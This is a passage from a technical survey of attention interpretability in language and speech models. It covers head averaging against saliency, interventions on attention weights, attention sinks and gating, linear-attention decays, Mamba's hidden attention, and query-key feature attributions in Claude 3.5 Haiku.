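### What averaging gains and loses

In the last layer of the English recogniser, the attention maps of the eight heads had correlations of 0.322 to 0.517 with the audio saliency map, while the average of the eight maps had a correlation of 0.588. Saliency measures an effect on the whole model's output, to which all the heads contribute, so one head's map can cover only part of that effect. Averaging over the layers as well lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.577, probably because the first two layers hardly match the saliency map.

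Papi and colleagues suggest that averaging could also make timestamps more robust. Results for Whisper only partly support this. Using ordinary word pieces instead of letters, Yeh and colleagues scored 64.0 by averaging the upper half of the decoder's layers and 41.2 with the fixed set of heads in Whisper's own software. But averaging all 384 heads mixed the few that track time with many that don't. An average also doesn't show which head attended where, so it reveals little about what any one head does.

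### Saliency as the yardstick

All these correlations treat saliency as the standard. Papi and colleagues call SPES a "silver reference" because there is no ground truth for relevance. Errors in SPES would lower the correlation even if attention were perfectly faithful. Such errors could arise because blanked-out audio, like text with missing words, may be unlike the training data.

Papi and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked parts of the recording in steps and measured how quickly the transcript got worse, with 100 as the best possible score. Attention scored 41.2, and SPES saliency, reduced to one value per time step, scored 52.9. Even this comparison favours SPES somewhat, because SPES also builds its scores by blanking out audio.

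The full saliency map scored 91.3. Much of the relevant sound lies in narrow bands below 2,000 Hz, and a single weight per time step can't show which band matters. However, producing the finer saliency maps took about 27 hours for the smallest model, while transcribing the same test set and saving the attention weights took two and a half minutes.

Accurate timestamps can't show which method is more faithful. *Gradient-Based Speech-to-Text Alignment for Any ASR Model* (Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney, 2026) compared attention with gradients in seven recognisers, including three language models that accept audio. On spontaneous speech, attention placed word boundaries more accurately than gradients at the audio input in six of them, after the researchers chose the best heads using labelled recordings. But, as with word alignments in translation, this measure counts a gradient that extends into the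 next word as an error even if the model used that word.

### Raising attention to function words

A correlation between cross-attention and saliency also doesn't show whether the weights affect the output. Both might peak at a word simply because its sound is there, even if moving the weight elsewhere wouldn't change the transcript. We can test this by intervening on the weights, just as we can intervene on a learned feature to test whether it matters.

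Sagar Dangal and Manoj Shakya tested changes to attention in language models in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. Attention falls steeply with distance. In GPT-2, the average weight on a token 80 positions back was 92% lower than on one 5 positions back. Dangal and Shakya proposed that articles, prepositions and punctuation might relay information across this distance. If so, increasing attention to them should help.

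They tested GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 on passages from English Wikipedia. In every head and layer, they added a constant δ to the attention score of each function token before the softmax:

e′_t = e_t + δ

The largest δ was 2, which multiplies exp(e_t) by about 7.4. The weights did move: average attention on function tokens 5 positions back rose by 16% in OPT, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and by 24% in the smaller Llama, from 0.0112 to 0.0139. These are relative increases in small weights, and the absolute increases were only 0.0018 and 0.0027.

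The predicted improvement did not appear in GPT-2 or the smaller Llama. OPT improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got slightly worse at longer distances. The larger Llama got worse by up to 5 points, though this result comes from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that the decline in attention mostly reflects the model's behavior rather than causing it, and that function tokens matter through what their hidden states contain.

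This may be right, but their evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. They report the effects as changes in "degradation", but the only percentage they define under that name is the fall in attention with distance, so it is unclear whether the experiment measured any change in predictions.

The check on the weights is also puzzling. If function tokens together hold a share s of a head's attention, setting δ to 2 should multiply each one's weight by 7.4 / (1 + 6.4s). The weights rose by only 16% to 24%, which would require function tokens to already hold about 80% of the attention. That is possible, but OPT's starting value of 0.0113 is also the average that Dangal and Shakya report for all tokens at this distance, so the check may not have isolated function tokens. They did not repeat the check at longer distances.

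The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the hidden states. Dangal and Shakya changed the scores in every layer, so the hidden states were different from the second layer onwards. Yet they describe the states at function tokens as already fixed when the extra attention reaches them.

A separate experiment tested whether models whose attention declines faster are worse at retrieving facts. Each prompt contained four facts about people with invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded 84.0% of the time and the smaller Llama 58.5%. Llama's attention declines faster than OPT's, so this pair fits the prediction, although Dangal and Shakya say the result is the opposite of what the decline in attention would predict. Better evidence for their view is that both models did better at longer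 distances, where attention was lower, but the spacing between the facts changed too.

All four models are small base models, with at most 3.2 billion parameters and no training to follow instructions, and the passages were no longer than 512 tokens. The effect of adding a constant to attention scores also evidently depends on which tokens receive it. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) added a constant to the scores of an instruction's tokens, in every head and layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Across 15 tasks, this made the model follow instructions at least as well as prompting alone did.

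### Redirecting four heads

An intervention needs its own checks. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a program that was meant to switch off single heads in GPT-2 but acted after the output matrix had mixed them. Its estimates of each head's importance barely correlated (0.057) with those from a correct version. Huang also warns that a test can't show harm from an ablation if the model already scores zero, and recommends comparing the chosen heads with random ones. Dangal and Shakya report no comparable control, such as applying the same increase to random content words.

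In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads in GPT-2 that tend to attend from a verb to its subject, so their heat maps seem to show the model working out the grammar. The test sentences had openings such as "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" suits the flower and "made" suits the bed. At the verb, they forced all four heads to put their entire weight on the wrong noun, "bed" in this example.

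They scored the model's preference on a scale where 1 means it treats "flower" as the subject and 0 means it treats "bed" as the subject. The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still favoured "flower". The effect of these heads did not differ significantly from that of random sets of four other heads for the chosen word pairs, but it did across the full range of possible next words.

The heat maps correctly showed that these heads attend to the subject, but the intervention showed that the prediction depends only partly on that attention. Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject may also reach the prediction by other routes. They tested 48 sentences of one type in one small model, so heads of this kind may matter more in other sentences or models.

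## Gates on each dimension and the attention sink

In most language models, much of the attention weight falls on the first token, whatever the text is about. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named such tokens attention sinks. The usual explanation, also given for BERT's separators and the closing tokens in translation models, is that the weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing to retrieve puts its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. For example, a head that attends from verbs to their subjects has nothing to retrieve when the current token is a comma. In a model that reads from left to right, every position can attend to the first token, so every head can use it this way.

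Evidence for this explanation comes from *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), which replaced softmax with a sigmoid. A sigmoid gives each token its own weight between 0 and 1, and the weights don't have to sum to anything. Models with up to 1 billion parameters then developed no sinks. A smaller change keeps softmax but adds 1 to the denominator:

α_t = exp(e_t) / (1 + exp(e_1) + … + exp(e_n))

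Suppose a head gives three tokens a score of −4 each. Ordinary softmax gives each a weight of one third, as though all three mattered. With the extra 1 in the denominator, each token gets a weight of about 0.02, and the head's output is close to zero. The extra 1 has the same effect as adding a token whose key and value are both zero.

### What a sink does to a heat map

A sink already works like a gate, as a short derivation in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows. If the first token's value is roughly zero, it drops out of the weighted sum, which leaves

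c ≈ (1 − α_1) × (weighted average of the other values),

where the average uses the other tokens' weights, rescaled to sum to 1. As with BERT's separators, more weight on the sink means a smaller output.

A head might put a weight of 0.83 on the first token and 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02 on the next three. On a heat map, the first cell is dark and the others are nearly white, so the differences among those three are hard to see. Deleting the first column and rescaling the rest gives 0.59, 0.29 and 0.12, which makes the differences visible. But the new map looks the same as that of a head that put all its weight on those three tokens, when this head put only 17% there.

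*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured the problem in models that answer questions about images. In the layer where the sinks were strongest, they held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. The researchers then edited the keys of these image tokens so they no longer attracted weight. In the four models with full attention and sinks, the freed weight went to another sink in the text, and attention on the target region of the image did not change. Forcing the freed weight onto the image instead raised attention on the target by up to 2.6 times, which would have made the heat maps look more convincing, but accuracy did not change.

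### A gate on the finished sum

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave attention heads an explicit way to reduce their output. Most of them work on Alibaba's Qwen models. Their gate acts after a head has added up its weighted values and before the output matrix W_O:

g = σ(W_g h_i)

c′[d] = g[d] × (α_1 v_1[d] + … + α_n v_n[d])

Here σ is the sigmoid function, W_g is a learned matrix, and h_i is the hidden state at the position collecting information, which also supplies the query. The finer version of g has one value for each dimension of the head's output, while the coarser version has a single value that scales the entire output.

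The finer version resembles the per-dimension attention of Choi and colleagues and of DiSAN, but instead of weighting each source token separately, it multiplies each dimension by one factor after the head has added up the tokens' contributions. The gate's value therefore doesn't show which tokens that dimension's content came from. With 20 tokens and 128 dimensions, per-dimension attention would use 2,560 weights, whereas a gated head uses 20 weights and 128 gate values.

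The gate can only shrink what ordinary attention produces, so it can't produce the (1.8, 1.8) from the earlier two-word example. But it can switch a dimension off for the whole text, which per-dimension attention can't do.

A gate can still change which token contributes most. Suppose two tokens have equal weights of 0.5 and values of (3, 0) and (0, 2). They contribute (1.5, 0) and (0, 1). With gate values of 0.1 on the first dimension and 0.9 on the second, the contributions become (0.15, 0) and (0, 0.9), so the second token now contributes six times as much as the first. The heat map shows 0.5 for both tokens with or without the gate. A single gate value per head would have shrunk both contributions by the same factor, so the first token would still have contributed more.

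### How fine the gate has to be

Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants. The table gives results for a model that uses about 2.5 billion of its 15 billion parameters for each token. They trained each version on 400 billion tokens. The third column shows the first token's share of attention, averaged over heads and layers.

| Gate | Perplexity | Weight on first token | Average gate value |
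|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% | – |
| One value per head | 5.792 | 7.3% | 0.172 |
| One value per dimension | 5.761 | 4.8% | 0.116 |
| Per dimension, shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% | 0.271 |
| Per dimension, applied to the values | 5.820 | 29.7% | 0.221 |
| Per dimension, the same for every input | 5.917 | 36.4% | 0.335 |
| Per dimension, never below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1% | 0.653 |

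One value per head achieved 88% of the finest scores' improvement in perplexity and 94% of their reduction in the first token's weight, with 1.6 million extra parameters instead of 201 million. The derivation above would suggest this result for the sink, since the factor 1 − α_1 is one number per head and one number per head is enough to replace it.

The remaining 0.031 difference in perplexity may come from added parameters rather than from the finer gating. When Qiu and colleagues added 201 million parameters as extra heads, without any gate, perplexity fell by 0.073.

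Results were more mixed for a smaller model with 48 layers and 1.7 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues narrowed another part of the network to keep the total parameter count the same with and without gates. Perplexity fell from 7.421 to 7.370 with one gate value per head and to 7.288 with one per dimension, so here the per-head gate achieved only 38% of the per-dimension gate's improvement. Yet the per-head gate scored higher on four of six benchmarks, including general knowledge and school mathematics. Each design has a single figure, with no measure of variation between training runs, so it is hard to say how much per-dimension gating adds, though the case for having some gate is much stronger.

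### Gates that are mostly closed

The gate values are low on average, and in the per-dimension version many are close to zero. Qiu and colleagues call this sparsity and argue that the gates filter out context irrelevant to the current token. The lower rows of the table show tests of what the gate needs to replace the sink.

A gate that can't go below 0.5 can't switch a head off, and the sink stays almost as strong as it is without a gate. A gate with fixed values can't open for one token and close for the next, and the first token keeps 36.4% of the attention weight. When heads share a gate, the first token gets 30.1%. That is more than a third less than without a gate, although Qiu and colleagues write that sharing does not reduce attention to the first token. A large sink remains, probably because different heads have nothing to fetch at different tokens, and a shared gate can't close one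 head without closing the others.

The gate on the values comes closest to per-dimension attention. Each source token has its own gate values, so its effective weight in dimension d is α_t × g_t[d], which differs between tokens and between dimensions. But g_t[d] depends only on the source token, so it is the same for every position that attends to that token. This may be why heads still need the sink.

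The table also shows that losing the sink explains little of the improvement in perplexity. The shared gate achieved 85% of the best gain with most of the sink still in place. Normalising each head's output, with no gate, lowered perplexity to 5.847. Qiu and colleagues suggest that perplexity also improves because a non-linear step between W_V and W_O lets the layer compute more. Without one, these two linear steps amount to a single linear step.

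The sink seems to matter more when a model has to handle texts longer than those it was trained on. On a test of long inputs, the gated model scored 79.8 at 32,000 tokens and the ungated model scored 79.5. After an adjustment extended both models to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at the new length and the ungated model scored 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the ungated model relies on its sink to adjust its attention weights and that the extension disrupts this, but they don't explain it rigorously.

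Heat maps from a gated model are easier to read because the dark first column is largely gone and the weights on the other tokens stand out. They are also more misleading, because that column showed when a head was contributing little, and this information is now in the gate. On average, the per-dimension gate reduced the size of the head outputs from 0.71 to 0.05, which is about their size in the ungated model. A head can therefore have a sharp, sensible-looking map while its gate blocks nearly everything it collected, so readers need to see the gate values alongside the map.

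A researcher also can't add a gate to an existing model to clean up its maps. Gated attention requires training from scratch, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), so the cleaner maps describe a different model. The survey also says that researchers don't yet understand well how gates prevent sinks during training. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) offers a partial explanation: an active gate also weakens the gradients that reach the first token's value, so training has less opportunity to build up a sink.

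### Memory that fades at a different rate in each dimension

Other recent designs put per-dimension numbers inside the attention mechanism. Ordinary attention keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Linear attention combines them in one fixed-size matrix per head, S, and updates it at every token. Because new material keeps being added to S, the model has to remove some of the old.

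Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, introduced a version called Kimi Delta Attention, or KDA. Its update, as Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DASC*, write it, is

S_t = S_{t−1} Diag(a_t) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

The layer computes the vector a_t from the current token, with one decay between 0 and 1 for each dimension of the key. Read from left to right, the update fades the old memory, erases what it held under the current key, and writes the new value under that key. The number β_t sets how strongly the update erases and writes. The output is S_t q_t, where q_t is the current query. If all dimensions share one decay, KDA becomes its predecessor, Gated DeltaNet, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out.

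A dimension with a steady decay factor of 0.99 per token keeps 37% of its content after 100 tokens, while one with 0.5 keeps almost nothing. *Super Apriel* (2026) describes this difference as letting some dimensions maintain lasting factual associations while others quickly update a working memory.

These decays don't give each dimension of a source token its own weight, however. Leave out the erasing step and set β to 1. Position i then receives v_t from token t, multiplied by

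q_i[1] k_t[1] A[1] + q_i[2] k_t[2] A[2] + …,

where A[d] is the product of the decays in dimension d since token t. This sum is a single number, and it scales the whole of v_t. The erasing step changes the number but not this fact. Despite its many decays, KDA therefore has one weight per token in each head, like ordinary attention, except that the weight can be negative and the weights don't have to sum to 1. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) goes a step further with a separate writing strength for each dimension of the value, which does give a token different weights in different dimensions.

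Yu and colleagues tested whether the decays show which dimensions matter later. They wanted to save only part of a model's memory after a shared opening text. They used the trained weights to estimate how many tokens each dimension takes to lose 99.9% of its content. A dimension with the median decay takes about 9 tokens in Kimi Linear and about 116 in the newer Kimi K3. They then set the fast-fading dimensions of the saved memory to zero and let the model continue.

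Kimi Linear answered 61.3% of graduate-level science questions correctly with a cut-off of 16 tokens, compared with 61.9% with its full memory. Zeroing the same number of dimensions at random gave 57.5%. Ranking by decay beat the random average in all 15 comparisons on reasoning tasks for Kimi Linear and all 15 comparisons for Kimi K3. Results were mixed for Qwen3-Next, which has one decay per head.

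This removal test includes a random control and resembles Serrano and Smith's ranked removals, but it ranks dimensions of memory instead of words. It shows that slow-fading dimensions carry more usable information forward, but not what that information is or which token supplied it. A fast-fading dimension may still matter for the next few words. Yu and colleagues warn that their decay profiles don't measure the importance of the dimensions they omit.

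Different decay rates don't prove that the dimensions serve different useful purposes. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) trained single-layer models to copy text. In KDA, only 72 of the 128 dimensions in each head kept their content for long, and the others erased nearly everything at each step. The KDA models copied less accurately than models with one decay per head. The latter had learned to forget so little that fixing their decay at 1 made no difference. Forgetting may be more useful in language modelling than in copying. In *Integral DeltaNet* (2026), a model with 340 million parameters had its lowest perplexity when two further gates, for reading and for updating memory, also had one value per dimension.

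### Hidden attention in Mamba

Mamba, a recurrent design from 2023, does have a weight for each dimension of each source token, though it never computes these weights explicitly. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived them. Each dimension of the input, which they call a channel, has its own small memory vector m. Let x_t be the input in that dimension at token t. Then

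m_t = A_t m_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t · m_t

A_t makes the old memory fade, B_t controls what the layer writes, and C_t controls what it reads. All three depend on the current token. Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly gives the output at position i as a weighted sum of the inputs so far, in which token j has the weight

C_i · (A_i × … × A_{j+1}) B_j

This looks like an attention weight, except that each dimension has its own. A small image classifier built on Mamba has 384 maps of these weights per layer, compared with three in a transformer of similar size. The weights in Mamba can be negative and don't sum to 1, and they leave out a gate that Mamba applies to y afterwards.

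*Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025) says these extra matrices allow "finer-grained tracking" of how tokens influence one another. But Ali and colleagues averaged the maps over all dimensions before using them as explanations, which loses the detail, as in the two-word example. Negative weights make the loss worse. If a token has a weight of 0.6 in one dimension and −0.6 in another, those weights average to zero even though the token affects both dimensions.

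They tested the averaged maps on image classifiers by blacking out parts of each picture, starting with either the most or the least relevant. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, in percent. A good explanation should give a low figure when the most relevant parts are blacked out first and a high figure when the least relevant are.

| Method | Mamba, most relevant first | Mamba, least relevant first | Transformer, most relevant first | Transformer, least relevant first |
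|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 17.3 | 34.0 | 20.7 | 40.8 |
| Attention rollout | 18.8 | 41.9 | 20.6 | 43.5 |
| Attention with gradients | 16.6 | 39.6 | 15.4 | 48.1 |

Ali and colleagues caution that Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, which would lower both of its figures. The gap between the two orders is a fairer measure. For rollout, it is about 23 points in both models, so Mamba's averaged hidden maps are about as informative as the transformer's. With gradients, the gap grows to 33 points in the transformer but stays at 23 in Mamba. They also checked whether the maps covered the object in the picture, which tests the maps' plausibility but not whether they show what the classifier used, since it may rely on the background.

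*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) counted the dimensions in which the first token acts as a sink. Their share rose with depth and was higher for the first token than for any other position. Mamba has no softmax, so the requirement that weights sum to 1 can't be the only cause of sinks. The paper also found that most first tokens end up with representations that have only one coordinate clearly different from zero. If that is the vector the weights multiply, a large weight on the first token adds almost nothing in all but one dimension.

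Nobody seems to have tested whether Mamba's separate maps explain an output better than their average does. A test could multiply each weight by the input it scales and by that dimension's effect on the answer, then add up the results for each token. Masking tokens in order of these totals, and separately in the order given by the averaged map, would show whether the separate maps explain the output better.

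### Gates in the models of 2026

Both kinds of gate are now common in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists several models from 2026 that combine KDA with other attention layers.

| Model | Released in 2026 | KDA layers | Other attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open 2 | July | 36 | 12, gated |
| Kimi K3 | July | 69 | 24, gated |
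| Ling 3.0 Flash | August | 35 | 7, gated |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August | 34 | 11 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | October | 63 | 9, gated |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | 69 | 24, gated |

Meta's Muse Spark Open, Tencent's Hy4 and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small use gated attention without KDA. Qwen3.8 27B combines gated attention with Gated DeltaNet, which has one decay per head. The catalogue rarely specifies whether an output gate has one value per head or one per dimension, but LFM3, a small model from Liquid AI, has one per head.

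An ordinary heat map can cover only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers, because the KDA layers never compute softmax weights. Even in those 24, the gate affects how much of each head's output goes forward. Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3.1 Pro adds a learned indexer, which first selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query, and the 24 layers attend only to those. A blank cell in one of their maps may therefore mean that the indexer left the token out before any head could give it a weight.

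## Splitting attention scores into pairs of learned features

Gates and decays control how much of a token's content a layer lets through, but they don't explain why a head attended to that token. In an ordinary transformer head, the weight depends on the attention score, a single number for each pair of tokens. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2025) introduces a method for splitting this number into parts that a person can read, called query-key attributions.

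The method fills a gap in Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs, which trace a model's output back through its learned features. The first graphs treated the attention weights as fixed, so when a model completed a sentence with "Sally" by copying an earlier "Sally", the graph showed the copying but not why the model had attended to that word. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that this made the graphs useless for many prompts.

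### One score as a sum over pairs

A learned feature is a direction in the space of hidden states. The network that finds these directions is usually a sparse autoencoder, which Liu and Deng (2026) describe in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* It encodes a hidden state as a long list of activations, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the state by adding up the directions of the active features. The rebuilt state is never quite right, so

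h_t = a_1(t) f_1 + a_2(t) f_2 + … + b + r_t

Here f_n is the direction of feature n, a_n(t) is its activation at token t, b is a constant vector called the bias, and r_t is the error.

The attention score is q · k_t / √d_k, where q = W_Q h_i and k_t = W_K h_t. Combining the two matrices gives

e_t = h_iᵀ M h_t, with M = W_Qᵀ W_K / √d_k

This expression is bilinear, which means that if either hidden state is a sum, the score is the sum of what its parts would score. Writing both states as sums of features therefore gives

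e_t = Σ a_m(i) a_n(t) (f_mᵀ M f_n) + bias terms + error terms,

where the sum covers every pair of a feature m at the position collecting information and a feature n at token t. Each term multiplies three numbers: the activation of the query-side feature, the activation of the key-side feature, and the strength of their interaction in this head. The interaction can be negative, in which case the pair lowers the score.

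The bias terms pair b with the features on the other side or with itself, and the error terms are those containing r_i or r_t. The feature pairs add up to the score only when all of these terms are included. Most models also normalise the hidden state before computing queries and keys, and Kamath and colleagues replace that step with a linear approximation. With 50 features active at each of the two tokens, there would be 2,500 feature pairs, so researchers sort them by size and read the labels of the largest.

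### Two equal scores with different causes

Suppose a model is about to write a surname, and a feature for "a surname comes next" has an activation of 1 at the current position. In one attention head, this feature has an interaction of 2 with the key-side feature "surname" and −2 with "occupation" (all numbers are invented). The text contains two candidates, "Smith" and "Baker".

At "Smith", the "surname" feature has an activation of 1.5, which gives 1 × 1.5 × 2 = 3. At "Baker", its activation is 2.5, so it contributes 5, but the "occupation" feature, with an activation of 1, contributes −2. Both tokens score 3. If they are the only two tokens, each gets a weight of 0.5 and a heat map shades them the same.

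"Baker" and "Smith" have equal weights, but removing a feature would affect them differently. Removing "occupation" from "Baker" raises its score to 5 and its weight to 0.88. Removing "surname" from "Baker" lowers its score to −2 and its weight to less than 0.01, whereas removing "surname" from "Smith" lowers its score to 0 and its weight to about 0.05. Explaining why the model weighted the two names equally requires the three terms rather than the two scores.

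### Why Claude copied "Sally"

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model that is now several generations old. The model continued the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally".

To find the heads worth examining, they calculated how much each head contributed to the copying. If feature s at token t feeds feature u at position i, one head's share of the link is

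a_s(t) a_u(i) (f_uᵀ W_O W_V f_s) × α_t

This resembles weighing a token by the vector it contributes, but it follows a single feature at each end. The number of possible chains of heads between the two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training features on the hidden states of every layer, so that each link crosses only one layer of heads. But the links through the feed-forward networks are then no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

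A small set of heads linked the first "Sally" to the output. Two kinds of match raised these heads' scores at that token, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" in about 3% to 10% of the model's heads, and only in the computation of those heads' attention scores. With the feature removed, the model stopped copying the name completely and predicted common names for aunts instead.

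This is good evidence for the explanation. The intervention left the values alone, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. The model also still predicted an aunt's name, so the change had not simply damaged it. Kamath and colleagues suspect that they had to alter so many heads because later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

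The aunt feature at "Sally" also needs explaining, since the name itself doesn't indicate an aunt. Kamath and colleagues traced it to other heads that attend from "Sally" to the word before it. Those heads mainly matched a "first name" feature on the query side with a "title preceding a name" feature on the key side. The aunt feature that later drew attention to "Sally" therefore came from the preceding word.

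With "Aunt Mary Sue" in place of "Aunt Sally", two matches contributed independently to the attention on "Sue". A "Mary" feature matched a "token after Mary" feature, and the aunt-or-uncle feature matched a "name of aunt or uncle" feature. The mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", contributed little. The head must therefore compare tokens along at least two directions. With only one, each pair's contribution would be a query-side number times a key-side number. The product of the two mixed contributions would then equal the product of the two matching ones, so the mixed ones couldn't both be small while the matching ones were large.

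### Choosing answer B

The second case is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Claude answered "B". The earlier attribution graph had a direct link from the letter "B" in the question to the "B" in the answer, which doesn't help explain why Claude chose it.

The query-key attributions showed that the heads responsible pair a "correct answer" feature on the key side with two query-side terms. One is a feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question, and the other is a bias that is always present. Because of the bias, these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and the multiple-choice feature makes them do so more strongly when the model has to pick one.

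Kamath and colleagues tested this by reducing the "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B, first alone and then while adding it to the tokens of option A or option C. They report that these interventions confirmed the mechanism. They could therefore explain how the model found the answer it had marked as correct, but not how the "correct answer" feature came to be active at "1945". In the graph, features for the year and for the end of the war both seemed to contribute, but the error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

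A third case shows why the choice of head matters. The model answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Similar features at "banana" contributed to both answers, but through different heads. In what Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, the pairing of yellow and banana raised the attention score, while red and banana lowered it. These effects were reversed in the discordance heads.

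In the "yellow" prompt, Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads. Attention to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the model's answer changed to "No". The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. In either case, the researchers found no clear sign that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the one in the prompt.

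### What the pairs leave out

Query-key attributions explain a score, but the head uses a weight, which softmax computes from the scores of all the tokens. A head may attend to one token mainly because something lowered the scores of the others. Kamath and colleagues say that their method doesn't directly explain this competition between tokens. The negative terms at the other tokens are available, but someone has to look through them by hand.

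Some terms have no effect on the weights. For example, the key-side bias b is the same at every token, so its pairing with a query-side feature adds the same amount to every score, apart from differences in normalisation. Such a term could still appear at the top of a list sorted by size. The query-side bias can affect the weights because it is paired with different key-side features at different tokens, as in the multiple-choice case.

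Liu and Deng found the same problem on a larger scale. They computed the scores that pairs of features would produce in the next layer's heads. The totals were strongly positive in the middle layers of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, but negative in almost every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Both models attend normally because attention depends only on the differences between scores.

The features are also imperfect, and whatever they fail to reconstruct goes into error terms that have no labels. Many models rotate queries and keys by token position, and this positional information isn't in the hidden state. Kamath and colleagues left position for future work, although explaining attention in a text that mentions two aunts would presumably require it.

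### A head with three unrelated behaviours

These cases show what a head does on one prompt, which can give a misleading idea of what it does in general. In May 2026, Luger, Kamath and colleagues introduced *HeadVis*, an interactive tool for examining a head across many texts. It combines attention maps with query-key attributions. The researchers again studied Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a head in an early layer that helps track line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed that the same head also attends from the end of a long word to its beginning, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from the second part of a year to the first. Claude's tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776".

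Luger and colleagues checked whether these were three separate behaviours. For the token pairs on which the head had the largest output, they plotted its queries, keys and outputs along the directions of greatest variation. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. This is only a first check, since directions with a lot of variation may not affect the attention score. But the result agrees with the attention maps, and few examples fell outside the three groups.

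A researcher who had studied this head only on line breaks would have described it accurately for that task but wrongly for most others. Even the fuller description was incomplete, because when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. That limit had not been visible in the attention maps or the query-key attributions for single examples.

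The head that selects multiple-choice answers is the opposite case. The texts on which it was most active contained no multiple-choice questions. In them, it seemed to help the model repeat something from earlier in the text, such as which of two speakers comes next in a dialogue. Different pairs of features raised the score each time, and the multiple-choice query feature was never active together with the key feature for sentiment. But the head's key matrix maps many of these features, which are almost at right angles in the hidden state, to nearly the same direction. A list of pairs would therefore suggest many behaviours, but Luger and colleagues' best guess is that there is only one. They aren't fully convinced, because they have examined only a handful of examples and can't describe the behaviour precisely enough to test the idea.

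### The city that doesn't belong

Another head attends mostly between names of places and people. Its maps were hard to interpret until Luger and colleagues wrote sentences with one item out of place. For instance, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did.

They then generated 185 sentences that each say five cities are in the same country, when one of the five is elsewhere. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to the other four. This may be because, after subtracting the averages, the head's query for a country had a mean cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with the keys of cities elsewhere. The hidden states of a country and its own cities, before W_Q and W_K are applied, had a cosine of 0.17, so the head reverses the sign.

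A single token's attributions can't explain how it competes with other tokens for attention. Suppose the four domestic cities score −2 each and the foreign one scores 0. Softmax over the five gives the foreign city a weight of 0.65 and each of the others 0.09. A heat map would show one dark cell, for the foreign city, even though its score of 0 reflects no match. The cell is dark because the head lowered the other four scores, so the explanation is in the terms that make up those scores.

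In ordinary text the pattern was less clear. In one passage, the head put a weight of 0.87 on the word "a" when attending from "Ivory", the first word of "Ivory Coast", though the two words are unrelated. According to the query-key attributions, the pair that raised the score most was a feature for Ivory Coast, active at "Ivory", and one for Zambia, active at "a". The passage, about a trip to Zambia, mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. An earlier head had attended from "a" to that name and written Zambian features into the hidden state at "a".

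When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, it was 0.10. This fits a head that avoids pairs from the same place. But when they tried the other 51 African countries, the median weight was only 0.27, so a typical African country other than Zambia produces about three quarters of the fall. The remaining difference between 0.27 and 0.08 supports the explanation, but much of the 0.87 must be due to something else about "Ivory Coast".

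A reader could not have found the connection to Zambia from the words "Ivory" and "a" alone. Luger and colleagues think they have found part of what this head does with places. Some of the head's other examples show attention between places in the same region, with no odd one out, and some aren't about places.

### Comparing matched and unmatched tokens

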